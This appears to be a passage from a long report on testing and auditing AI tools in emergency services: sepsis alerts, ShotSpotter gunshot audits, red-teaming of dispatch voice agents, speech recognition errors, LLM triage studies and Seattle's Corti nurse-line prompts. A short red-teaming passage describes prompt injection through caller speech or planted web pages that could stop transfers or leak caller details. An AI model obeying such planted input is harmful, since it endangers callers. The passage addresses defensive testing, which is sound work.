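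The new version mostly no longer relies on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. In the four-system study, the ranking score fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before those signs appeared. At Mass General Brigham, it did not fall under Sepsis-3 when researchers excluded scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

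Most studies give each patient one result, based on the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest score of the stay. Tuttle and colleagues object that patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert, because they stayed a median of under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with sepsis. When the researchers checked the model every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the ranking score dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every correct one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, though its results depend on the choice of eight hours.

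Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours after each alert lowered the ranking score to 0.53, probably because an early false alert suppressed the later, correct one. A dispatch centre could create the same fault by letting a dispatcher dismiss an alert for the rest of a call, since no second warning would appear if a patient who was breathing at the start stopped two minutes later.

None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They doubt the result, partly because staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which by itself lowers the death rate.

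### When an alert changes the outcome

Effective treatment makes correct alerts look false in audits of live systems, a problem that Feng and colleagues describe. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and measured positive predictive value by about 65%.

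They also propose a correction. Let D mean that the patient deteriorates and A that the model raises an alert, and let E be the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the alerts bring about, which is negative if they help. Then

$$\text{PPV} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{E}{P(A)} \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{P(D \mid \text{no } A)\,P(\text{no } A)}{P(D) - E}$$

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without treatment, 300 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others would deteriorate, so the model's true positive predictive value is 30% and its sensitivity is 75%. If prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 150 of the 300, a simple audit will show a positive predictive value of 15% and a sensitivity of 60%. Here E is −150 in 10,000, or −0.015, and putting that value into the formulas gives the true figures.

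E is the weak point, because nobody observes what would have happened without the alerts. Ansari and colleagues estimate E from how well the treatment works, which requires data on everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Their method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

Alerts can also seem more accurate than they are because they influence the records used to check them. Ordering cultures and antibiotics is part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a doctor who orders them because of an alert makes the patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this may have inflated their results. They found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using the old version's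 alerts, so the effect was probably small. A dispatch centre would have the same problem if it judged stroke alerts by the codes that dispatchers entered after seeing them.

In the worst case, a model does harm and still scores well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that this can happen. For example, if software rated a patient as beyond saving and the service therefore sent a slower ambulance, the patient's death would count as a correct prediction. The paper also shows that a model's ranking score may fall after launch because doctors are using it well. Evaluators therefore have to consider patient outcomes alongside accuracy after launch.

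### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses a network of microphones to detect bangs and calculate where they came from. A company employee listens to each recording and decides whether it is gunfire. In 2021, Chicago sent police to sounds judged to be gunfire with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The auditors call all 50,176 alerts "confirmed" because a ShotSpotter employee had judged each sound to be probable gunfire. The 9.1% counts only cases in which officers filed a report of a crime such as a shooting, an armed robbery or the illegal use of a gun. The auditors included every homicide in this count, with or without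 a gun, which slightly favours the system.

Gaps in the records, by contrast, lower the share of alerts with evidence of a gun crime. Police gave no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and leaving those out raises the share to 10.9%. The auditors also kept about 8,400 records that the city had marked as duplicates. If all of these had a recorded outcome and none involved a gun crime, removing both groups would raise the share to about 14%. So poor records do not explain most of the alerts without evidence.

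SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects to calling those alerts false, because a gunman may pick up his shell casings, witnesses may refuse to talk, and officers may arrive late or have little time to search. The company is right. Of the alerts with a recorded outcome, police closed 70% under a catch-all code for other police services, which does not show whether anybody fired a gun.

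But the same uncertainty undermines SoundThinking's claimed false-positive rate of 0.5% across all its customers, which it attributes to the firm Edgeworth Analytics. SoundThinking does not explain how the analysts established that no gun had been fired, and an officer who finds an empty street usually cannot tell. On the Chicago data alone, the share of false alerts could be almost any figure up to about 90%. The 9.1% is still informative about police time, since a fruitless trip takes just as long whether or not there was a shot.

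SoundThinking also says that its alerts reported more than 800 gunshot victims in Chicago over the same period whom 911 callers did not report. That would be about one victim for every 63 alerts. Many residents would think the trips worthwhile if officers reached those people in time to help, but the count does not show when help arrived or how the victims fared.

The alerts affected bystanders too. At least 1,056 alerts led police to stop a total of 1,740 people, and officers recovered guns after 152 of those alerts. Some officers' reports mentioned how often alerts occurred in a neighbourhood instead of any particular alert. The auditors concluded that the technology had changed how some officers saw and treated people in those areas. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this, because it would be true even if every alert were correct.

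### New York's contract

New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) found that 13% of alerts matched confirmed shootings. That figure was for June 2023, when officers responded to 940 alerts, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*. In the best month the auditors reviewed, the share was 20%. The Comptroller distinguishes "unfounded" from "unconfirmed" alerts, but both count as failures in the 13% figure, so it has the same limitation as Chicago's 9.1%.

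SoundThinking said the auditors had used the wrong metrics. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, began their reply by pointing out that shootings in the city had risen by 50% in a week compared with the year before. That increase is not evidence that ShotSpotter worked well in New York, though it is a reason to want a good gunshot detector.

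The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* acknowledges that the company had nevertheless met its performance targets. The contract measured accuracy differently and imposed no penalty for false alerts. The Comptroller argued that this gave the company a strong incentive to over-report. An employee who is unsure about a bang can send the alert without exposing the company to a penalty. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* reports that the Comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract, saying that it broke the city's procurement rules. A dispatch centre buying a cardiac arrest detector could avoid the problem by setting targets for both missed cardiac arrests and false alerts, and checking the results against a registry that the supplier does not control.

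### Gunfire that nobody detected

Both cities' auditors started from the alerts, so they could not calculate how much gunfire the system missed. The sepsis researchers could calculate sensitivity because the model had scored every patient, including those it did not flag. No comparable list exists for gunfire. An auditor could find some of the missed gunfire by looking for gunshot patients and 911 reports of shots from the covered area that had no matching alert, much as a dispatch centre can sample its unflagged calls. This would still miss unreported shots that hit nobody.

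Treating a detector's alerts as ground truth can distort estimates of how often residents report gunfire. The Chicago report cites a 2016 Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents led to a 911 call reporting gunshots. The study took its incidents from ShotSpotter data. If some of those alerts were fireworks rather than gunfire, the true reporting rate was higher.

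The Chicago report also cites a study from St. Louis, where 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed the sensors. Police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%, but the researchers found no significant fall in crime that they could attribute to the system. If residents stop calling because they assume the sensors have detected the shots, the police are less likely to learn of shootings that the sensors miss.

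### What earlier tests could have found

A hospital could have discovered the first sepsis model's main fault without showing nurses any alerts, by running the model silently, discarding every score from after the first blood culture order, and checking how well the remaining scores predicted sepsis. Silent runs also revealed the dependence on definitions, the large number of repeated false alerts, and the harm caused by silencing them. A city could test gunshot sensors before signing a contract by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at known times and places. This would measure missed shots directly, which neither audit could do.

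Faults that came from outside the software could be found only in live use. No test in 2019 would have shown how COVID-19 would change the number of sepsis alerts, or how many alerts Michigan's nurses would tolerate. Testing also would not have shown that Chicago officers would come to see certain neighbourhoods differently, or that some St. Louis residents would stop calling 911.

A silent run is best done before launch, because the records are free of the alerts' influence only until staff start to see them. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side in their 2026 study, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A dispatch centre that skips a silent run before launch may find it hard to do one later.

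A model can also stay in use after its faults are published. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its model, while 95 were using the second.

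## Repeated red-teaming of emergency systems

The auditors in Chicago and the researchers in Michigan could only count errors that had already reached real people. A red team makes up its own calls, so it can find a failure before a real caller does. It can also repeat the call after every update to see whether the failure has come back.

### Running an exercise

Take a voice agent that answers a non-emergency line and should transfer any emergency to a dispatcher. An exercise could run like this:

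1. The team lists the harms the agent could do, from a stroke patient who never reaches a dispatcher to a noise complaint filed under the wrong street.
2. For each harm, the team writes several test callers. Each has a problem, a way of speaking, and some facts that he gives only if the agent asks. The team also writes down in advance what the agent ought to do, such as transferring the call within 30 seconds.
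3. Testers or software call a copy of the system, which runs the same version with the same settings but cannot send anyone out. The calls go through ordinary telephone equipment, because a clean recording would be easier to understand.
4. Clinicians and dispatchers grade each failure by what would have happened to the caller. A rude answer about parking is minor, while a polite one that leaves a man with chest pain at home is as serious as failures get.
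5. The supplier or the centre fixes the worst failures first. The team then tries reworded versions of those calls, in case the fix works only for the original wording.
6. Every failed call goes into the regression test set.
7. After each update, the team reruns the set and adds new calls, since a supplier can tune a system until it passes the old ones.

A red team's results depend heavily on which calls it writes. For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 pairs of calls to the police. The two calls in a pair differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. Eleven language models rated the urgency of each call, in English and Mandarin, on a five-level scale.

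In six pairs, which described violence in progress, the detail made almost no difference (0.015 of a level on average). In the other nine, where the right answer was debatable, the average difference was 0.207. When a man left a backpack at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the English rating by 0.385 of a level. When a man was following the caller home, describing him as Black lowered it by 0.22. A team that tested only clear-cut emergencies would have reported no bias, and testing only in English would have revealed about half the gender bias that appeared in Mandarin. These were general-purpose models reading text, so the figures do not describe any product that police use, but a centre could test its own system with the same pairs.

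### Failures that somebody causes

Software built on a language model can mistake its input for instructions. The input might come from a caller, or from a message or web page that somebody has planted for the system to read. A red team checks whether such input can stop a transfer, reveal another caller's details or change a record. Preventing every such mistake is hard, so limiting what the system can do is usually more dependable. For example, removing an agent's ability to cancel ambulances prevents it from cancelling one through either manipulation or accident.

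Synthetic voices make false reports easier to produce in large numbers. In a "swatting" call, a hoaxer reports a violent crime so that armed police will go to somebody's home. *Phoenix Police AI Call Triage Raises Governance Issues* (Sivesind, 2025) quotes a retired colonel who thinks a future AI system could help tell such calls from real emergencies. A red team would have to test both for hoaxes the system misses and for real emergencies it flags as hoaxes, because a system that has learned to detect hoaxes may also flag a terrified caller whose story sounds unlikely.

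A flood of calls, whether from an attacker or a storm, can fill the lines or slow the software. Testers can simulate one by placing far more calls to the copy of the system than the centre has ever received in an hour. They should run the test on the centre's own equipment or an exact duplicate. Sivesind reports that outdated hardware caused performance problems in Portland, Oregon, which led the city to give up the voice agent that Phoenix later adopted.

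An attacker who gets into a supplier's systems could alter the software at every centre that uses it. Test calls may not reveal this, since the altered software could behave normally until the attacker chooses to exploit it. The exercise should instead check whether staff can identify which version the centre is running, cut the connection to the supplier and keep answering calls.

### Callers whom the software mishears

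Most failures probably have no attacker behind them. The caller has an accent, or is shouting from across a room, and the software gets the words wrong. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Word error rate is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system transcribing audio from a police body-worn camera replaced 84 words, left out 46 and added 27 when 484 were spoken, an error rate of 32%. That figure comes from a single short transcript, and the recording had street noise and people talking over each other.

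Errors are rarer in good conditions, but many of them still matter. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a leading open-source system on recordings of 13 young men with West Yorkshire and East Midlands accents, chatting in a quiet room with microphones round their necks. About 10% of the transcribed text was wrong, compared with an average of about 4.4% for the best systems on a public leaderboard. The gap is probably wider, because the researchers counted a garbled phrase as one error where the usual formula would count several.

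The system's substitutions lost the original meaning 88.5% of the time. One turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that". The system got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It wrote "Eccleshill", a district of Bradford, as "a cool little", which an ambulance crew could not use as a location. It also left out 11 seconds of one man's speech.

A dispatcher reading the transcript might not notice the errors. About a quarter of the substitutions (26.5%), or roughly three a minute, made sense and sounded like the real words but meant something else. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns. The researchers, who have extensive training in phonetics, also missed errors in their first rounds of checking. A red team should therefore test the transcript and its human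 checker together.

Background noise also makes speech recognition less accurate, and some kinds have a much larger effect than others. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, added background sounds to 99 emergency dialogues in German and ran the resulting 1,980 recordings through six systems. When the noise was louder than the speech, the word error rate was about 20 percentage points higher than at the quietest setting. Compared with traffic noise, the noise of a large indoor space such as a train station added 8 points, and background conversation added less than one. The least accurate system was the one its developers had adapted to rescue work. Its error rate was 52 points above the best system's, probably because it was trained on less than two hours of such speech. A supplier's claim that a product is "trained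 on emergency calls" is therefore of little use without the number of hours of training speech. The voices were synthetic and the dialogues imitated ambulance crews at work, so error rates on real calls could be quite different.

Distress is harder to simulate. For *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) collected shouted and emotional speech on smartphones at various distances and found that recognition got worse as the phone got further away. A caller who puts the phone on the floor to start chest compressions creates this problem. *TRIDENT* points out that stress, noise and a switch into dialect often accompany real emergencies and make speech harder to recognise. Its design therefore moves callers up the queue when their transcripts have low confidence. A red team could check whether a centre's own system does this or leaves the callers whose speech it recognises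 least well until last.

A caller whose attacker is in the room may be able to answer only "mm-hm" or "uh-uh". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that, in evaluations, Google and Amazon systems got these sounds wrong in over 90% of cases, usually by dropping or distorting them. Any caller might also answer "uh-uh" when a dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing, and if the tool drops the sound, the transcript won't show that the patient isn't breathing.

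Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls*, argue that an agency cannot be sure a speech tool works unless it has evaluated the tool on the accents, ages and disabilities of everyone who might call. No agency could test every combination, but the principle is a good guide to which test callers to write. Harrington's speakers were all men aged 19 to 29, so their error rates don't show how well the software would understand a six-year-old, a man who stammers, or a grandmother who switches between Punjabi and English mid-sentence. A stroke can slur a patient's speech, so the software may have the most trouble understanding some of the callers who most need it to work.

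### Urgent cases put to language models

Even with a perfect transcript, a language model can misjudge how urgent a case is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and gave the service 16 versions of each. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

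All 64 responses concerned two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, the service never under-triaged. The 52% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general. The errors do suggest that it misses patients who are getting worse but can still speak in full sentences. A red team that tested only textbook emergencies would not find these errors.

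Details that should not matter also changed the answers. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they had not. This is worrying for emergency lines, where a relative often makes the call. A patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills got a message with a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case that gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results.

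The answer format can matter as much as the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency cases, without the 16 variations. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When patients wrote naturally and the models answered in their own words, they under-triaged 50% of the time, but every under-triaged answer recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The effect was reversed on a different asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in its own words. A centre should therefore test a system in the format callers will use, and decide beforehand whether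 "see someone today" counts as a failure.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of the chatbots' errors were towards too much urgency, but that they under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of those answers, so a centre could not have caught them by reviewing the cases where the model was unsure. The test messages contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, far more than most people in a crisis would volunteer.

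Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, report that language models working from nurses' telephone notes over-triaged up to 50% of cases on their own, but at most 2% when the researchers' system made them work through the guidelines that nurses use. The system also kept under-triage low. Test sets with many emergencies can make a cautious model look more accurate than it would be in use. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy on 50 cases, but half of those cases were emergencies. On a line where one call in 100 is an emergency, the same models might send many people to hospital unnecessarily.

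### What a clean run is worth

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases in a test to hospital, while the British health service's online symptom checker sent four. Five out of five is weak evidence. If a system fails on a share p of calls, it will pass n independent test calls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

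$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The times below assume 3.5 minutes a call, the average in Nashville according to Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024), in *Sim911*.

| Test calls with no failures | The failure rate could still be up to | Calling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.75 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 17.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 175 hours |
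| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,750 hours |

A team can make 300 test calls in a few days. If none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 6,000 failures a year on the Salt Lake Valley's 600,000 routine calls. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, or 60 failures a year, the team would need about 30,000 calls without a failure. Making them would take one full-time tester roughly a year, and an update could change the system in the first week.

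If one of the 300 calls fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Fixing the fault and rerunning that call does not return the bound to 1%, because the supplier has now prepared the system for that call. The team would need 300 new calls to establish the 1% bound again.

The bound also applies only to calls like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 callers spoke Nepali and none of their calls failed, the failure rate for Nepali speakers could still be 9.5%. If none of the 300 spoke Nepali, the test provides no evidence about that rate.

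Repeating a test call cannot replace writing a new one. Guey and colleagues ran each transcript 30 times on each model, but they used only ten different openings and closings and set the models to minimise random variation, so each set of 30 contained at most ten different calls. Responses to the same cases also give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent responses. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for under-triage ran from 1.8% to 15.9% because the 415 responses came from the same few cases and the same 15 chatbots. If the responses had been independent, the interval would have run from about 4% to 8%.

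Finally, the bound applies only to the version of the system that was tested. An update may leave most behaviour unchanged, and a clean rerun of the regression test set is some evidence of that, but there is no formula for how far the old bound still applies. Sometimes a team cannot repeat the old test. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August 2026 to repeat a few failed trials from March, two of the 15 chatbots were no longer available through the service they had used.

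Grading mistakes also weaken the bound. If graders notice only half the failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 2% even when they find none in 300 calls.

### Simulated callers

Software that simulates callers could make 30,000 calls affordable. The best-developed example for emergency lines is a training system that Vanderbilt University built with Nashville's 911 centre. Chen and colleagues drew on 11,841 recorded calls. A trainer picks an incident, a setting and a type of caller, and a language model simulates that caller. A second layer of software rejects replies that do not fit the scenario or that give a nonexistent address. With these additions, Google Maps could find 99% of the addresses the callers gave, compared with 61% for the language model alone.

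*Real-World Design and Deployment* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a training system with which 190 people had completed 1,120 sessions over ordinary telephone equipment. Its 100 kinds of caller differed in age, emotion, language and vulnerability. After trying early versions, the centre's staff told the developers that the variety of callers mattered more than the variety of incidents, which the developers had assumed was the main need. The staff's reason was that a call about a heart attack changes when the caller is panicking and not a native speaker. A red team could start from the same list of callers.

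The system's grading method may be even more useful. The developers turned 1,651 of the centre's rules, such as asking for the address within the first three turns, into formal checks. They used the language model only for narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address. On 1,244 real calls, the method's grades matched those of experts about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the best method that used only a language model. The same checks could score a voice agent, but an agent might follow every rule and still misunderstand the caller's answers.

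Nashville's system trains people, and neither paper used it to test an AI tool. There is also little evidence that its simulated callers are realistic enough for such a test. Ten staff members rated their realism 4.5 out of 5, and one said the simulated child refused to do anything until his mother arrived. Other measures compared the text of simulated calls with real transcripts. None of this shows whether speech recognition makes as many errors with simulated voices as with real ones.

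Experiments outside emergency services suggest that simulated users are too easy a test for AI systems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to decide what to do about a medical problem, most of them with a language model's help. Those who had a model's help chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases. When another language model played the patient, the figure was 57.3%. The simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted which problems real people would get wrong, and in 26 of 30 combinations of problem and model, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong. In 16 of 30 conversations with real people that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

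*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and that they lacked realistic frustration. This made the tested systems look better than they were. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated shoppers least accurately represented speakers of African American and Indian English, and exposed different failures than real people did. If emergency calls are similar, simulation would be least reliable for some of the callers a centre most needs to include in its tests.

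If a system handles 30,000 simulated calls without a failure, its failure rate with simulated callers is probably below 1 in 10,000, but the rate with real callers could be several times higher. Simulation is still an inexpensive way to rerun old failures after an update and to find obvious new ones. A centre could check how far to trust it by having local people place a few hundred of the same calls. If they cause three times as many failures as the simulated callers do, simulation is understating the failure rate.

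### Drills for staff

Drills extend the test to the people and equipment behind the software. An agent that correctly transfers a stroke patient's call has not helped much if nobody picks up. A team could place a test call in Punjabi at three in the morning and time how long the caller waits for someone who understands her. Such a test would be relevant in Phoenix, where the police department's voice agent supports 36 languages. The colonel Sivesind quotes hopes that the human backups can deal with problems in all 36.

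Drills can also test whether staff catch the software's mistakes. During a practice call, the organisers could put a wrong street name in the transcript or have the software suggest a nurse line for a patient with sepsis, then see what the dispatcher does. If most dispatchers miss the street name, the centre might require them to read every address back to the caller. Staff should know that drills happen, though not when, and the organisers must not run them on live calls.

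Fallback procedures also need repeated red-teaming, covering each way that staff actually work. In 1992, the London Ambulance Service's standby server failed in a set-up that nobody had tested. A useful drill is to cut off the supplier's service without warning halfway through a practice shift and check whether calls already with the voice agent reach a person or are dropped.

When a drill goes badly, someone should listen to the recording before deciding what to fix. Chen and Ma report that in Nashville, 28% of the errors that trainees blamed on the training system were their own. One trainee believed he had verified an address when he had only asked for it.

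### Examples without rates

Red-teaming finds examples of failure but does not by itself measure risk. A team that works hard enough will make almost any system fail, and the number of failures it finds depends partly on its skill and persistence. To estimate the overall failure rate, a centre has to weight the failure rate on each kind of call by how common that kind is. Red-teaming can roughly estimate the failure rate for each kind if the team writes enough different calls, but only live records show how common each kind is.

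Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice agent fails 20% of callers who whisper and 2% of those with a strong regional accent. If one caller in 2,000 whispers and one in five has the accent, then on 600,000 calls a year the agent fails 60 people who whisper and 2,400 with the accent, even though the failure rate for whispering is ten times higher. The centre might still fix the whispering first, because a person who has to whisper may be in much greater danger.

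The calculation doesn't work for attackers, because they choose which kind of call to make. It also leaves out every kind of call the team did not think of. For severe failures, though, a centre often doesn't need to know the rate. If a voice agent tells one test caller with a collapsing airway to try again in the morning, the centre has enough reason to take it off calls until someone finds out why.

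None of the tests described above is one that an emergency service ran, repeated after an update and published. Sivesind reports that a city representative spoke of "extensive testing, verification, and certification" before Phoenix's launch. Sivesind's account describes trials and a limited public rollout but no red-teaming. The department planned formal reviews after 30, 60 and 90 days, covering call volume and satisfaction. These measures could miss a caller whom the agent had wrongly reassured, because the call would still count towards volume and the caller might well report being satisfied.

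## Seattle, New Orleans and other reported cases

No red-team results have been published for AI on real emergency lines, so outsiders learn about it mostly from reporters, council hearings and lawsuits. Seattle is the best-documented case, largely because of one journalist, Daniel Beekman of The Seattle Times. The city's Fire Department uses software from Corti, the company whose cardiac arrest detector was used in the Copenhagen trial. Seattle's alerts flag patients who may need less help than the dispatcher thinks, whereas Copenhagen's flagged patients who might need more.

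### Seattle, from finished calls to live prompts

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that Corti first used Seattle's calls to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrests. The data-sharing agreement that the company and the Fire Department signed in 2019 described access to real 911 calls as critical for training the software.

The same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that experimenting with AI on medical calls carried equity risks. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* says she knew of research on racial and gender bias in AI and worried that such bias could affect life-or-death decisions. Her memo also covered accents and disabilities, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended several precautions, including a plan for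 telling the public, but the department apparently did almost nothing about them. News outlets first reported on the memo in November 2026.

Around 2019 the department also rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software. At first it used the AI only to review finished calls, checking whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. According to Corti, staff had previously done this by downloading the audio, pausing it to read the timestamps and pasting them into a spreadsheet, which could take 30 to 40 minutes per call. An error in such a review might lead to unfair criticism of a dispatcher, but it cannot delay the ambulance for that call.

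The nurse line opened in February 2022, and the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

In December 2023 the department connected Corti's software to the nurse line. The software began monitoring every 911 medical call live and showing the dispatcher a message when it classed a call as suitable for the nurse line. The city did not tell callers or hold a public review.

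In a 2024 Corti news release, the Fire Department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers. A department spokesperson corrected this to 32% in May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking about the AI. If the nurse line received 9,000 calls a year after the increase, the corrected figure would mean about 2,200 extra transfers a year instead of 3,000.

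Neither figure shows whether the extra transfers were appropriate, because the number would rise just as much whether or not the callers the software picked out needed an ambulance. An increase in calls may also explain part of the rise.

Sayre had expected the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent in using the nurse line, which some used much more than others. He told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He also said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls, although the tool had no published results for patients.

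In September 2025 Seattle listed Corti's triage work among its completed AI pilots (Sundberg, 2025, *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details*). The live prompts had been running for 21 months by then, and they continued. A new city policy required employees to do a racial equity review before using AI in a new way, but it isn't clear that this would apply to a use that had begun two years earlier.

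The department, which was paying Corti about $260,000 a year, had no figures to share when Beekman asked in May 2026 whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that officials told the city council's public safety committee on 8 September that the University of Washington was evaluating the program. The officials did not immediately say what the university was measuring or when it would finish.

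By November, experts were calling on the city to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. Suspension would be simpler here than with a voice agent, because dispatchers could still use their own judgement to transfer calls. But if the prompts account for the whole 32% rise, and the line receives 9,000 calls a year, switching them off would send about six more calls a day to ambulances, which the city says are already stretched.

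### The defence

The Fire Department's main defence is that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti's spokesperson said that the software supports dispatchers without replacing or overriding clinical judgement. The spokesperson also said that dispatchers follow the department's own protocols and that the rise in transfers was in line with them.

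Lombard also called the department's approach conservative because it used the AI on finished calls for years and then limited the live prompts to the nurse line. In KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026), Fire Chief Harold Scoggins described the nurse line as a response to rapidly rising call numbers and a limited number of vehicles. Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* reports that the city and AMR say the line helps less urgent patients as intended and lets crews reach true emergencies faster.

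Corti says it does not own Seattle's data and is not allowed to use it to train models for other customers. Lombard says that patients' confidential information is not at risk and that the department will be open about its AI from now on.

Much of this is reasonable. A city that sends an ambulance to every minor complaint may have none free for a dying patient, and software can check far more finished calls than staff can. The lack of penalties also matters. Emily Brice, who runs a health law charity in the region, told Beekman that rewarding dispatchers for agreeing with the AI could weaken their role as a check on it.

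But the argument that dispatchers make the final decision is in tension with the claim that the prompts work. If the prompts caused the rise in transfers, dispatchers sent about a third more callers to the nurse line than they would have without them. They formally made those decisions, as did the dispatchers in the Swedish trial, who chose the recommended patient much more often when they could see the recommendation. Judging how good a check dispatchers are requires knowing how often they reject a prompt and how often they are right to, but the city has shared neither number.

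Dispatchers may also become worse at catching the AI's errors over time. Sundberg cites a study of doctors who regularly used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Within six months, their detection rate without the AI had fallen from 28% to 22%. The linguist Emily Bender told Sundberg that the human in the loop sometimes takes the blame for an error and so shields the organisation that chose to automate.

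Presenters at the September hearing said that ambulance response times seemed to have improved (Steen, 2026, *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*). The improvement may be real, because each caller who needs only advice leaves an ambulance free. It could also come from leaving slower responses out of the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ambulances reach 90 patients in 8 minutes and 10 less urgent patients in 40, an average of 11.2 minutes. If the department transfers those 10 to a nurse line and nobody times the ambulances sent through it, the average falls to 8 minutes, even though ambulances reach no patient sooner.

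### Waits that the city did not track

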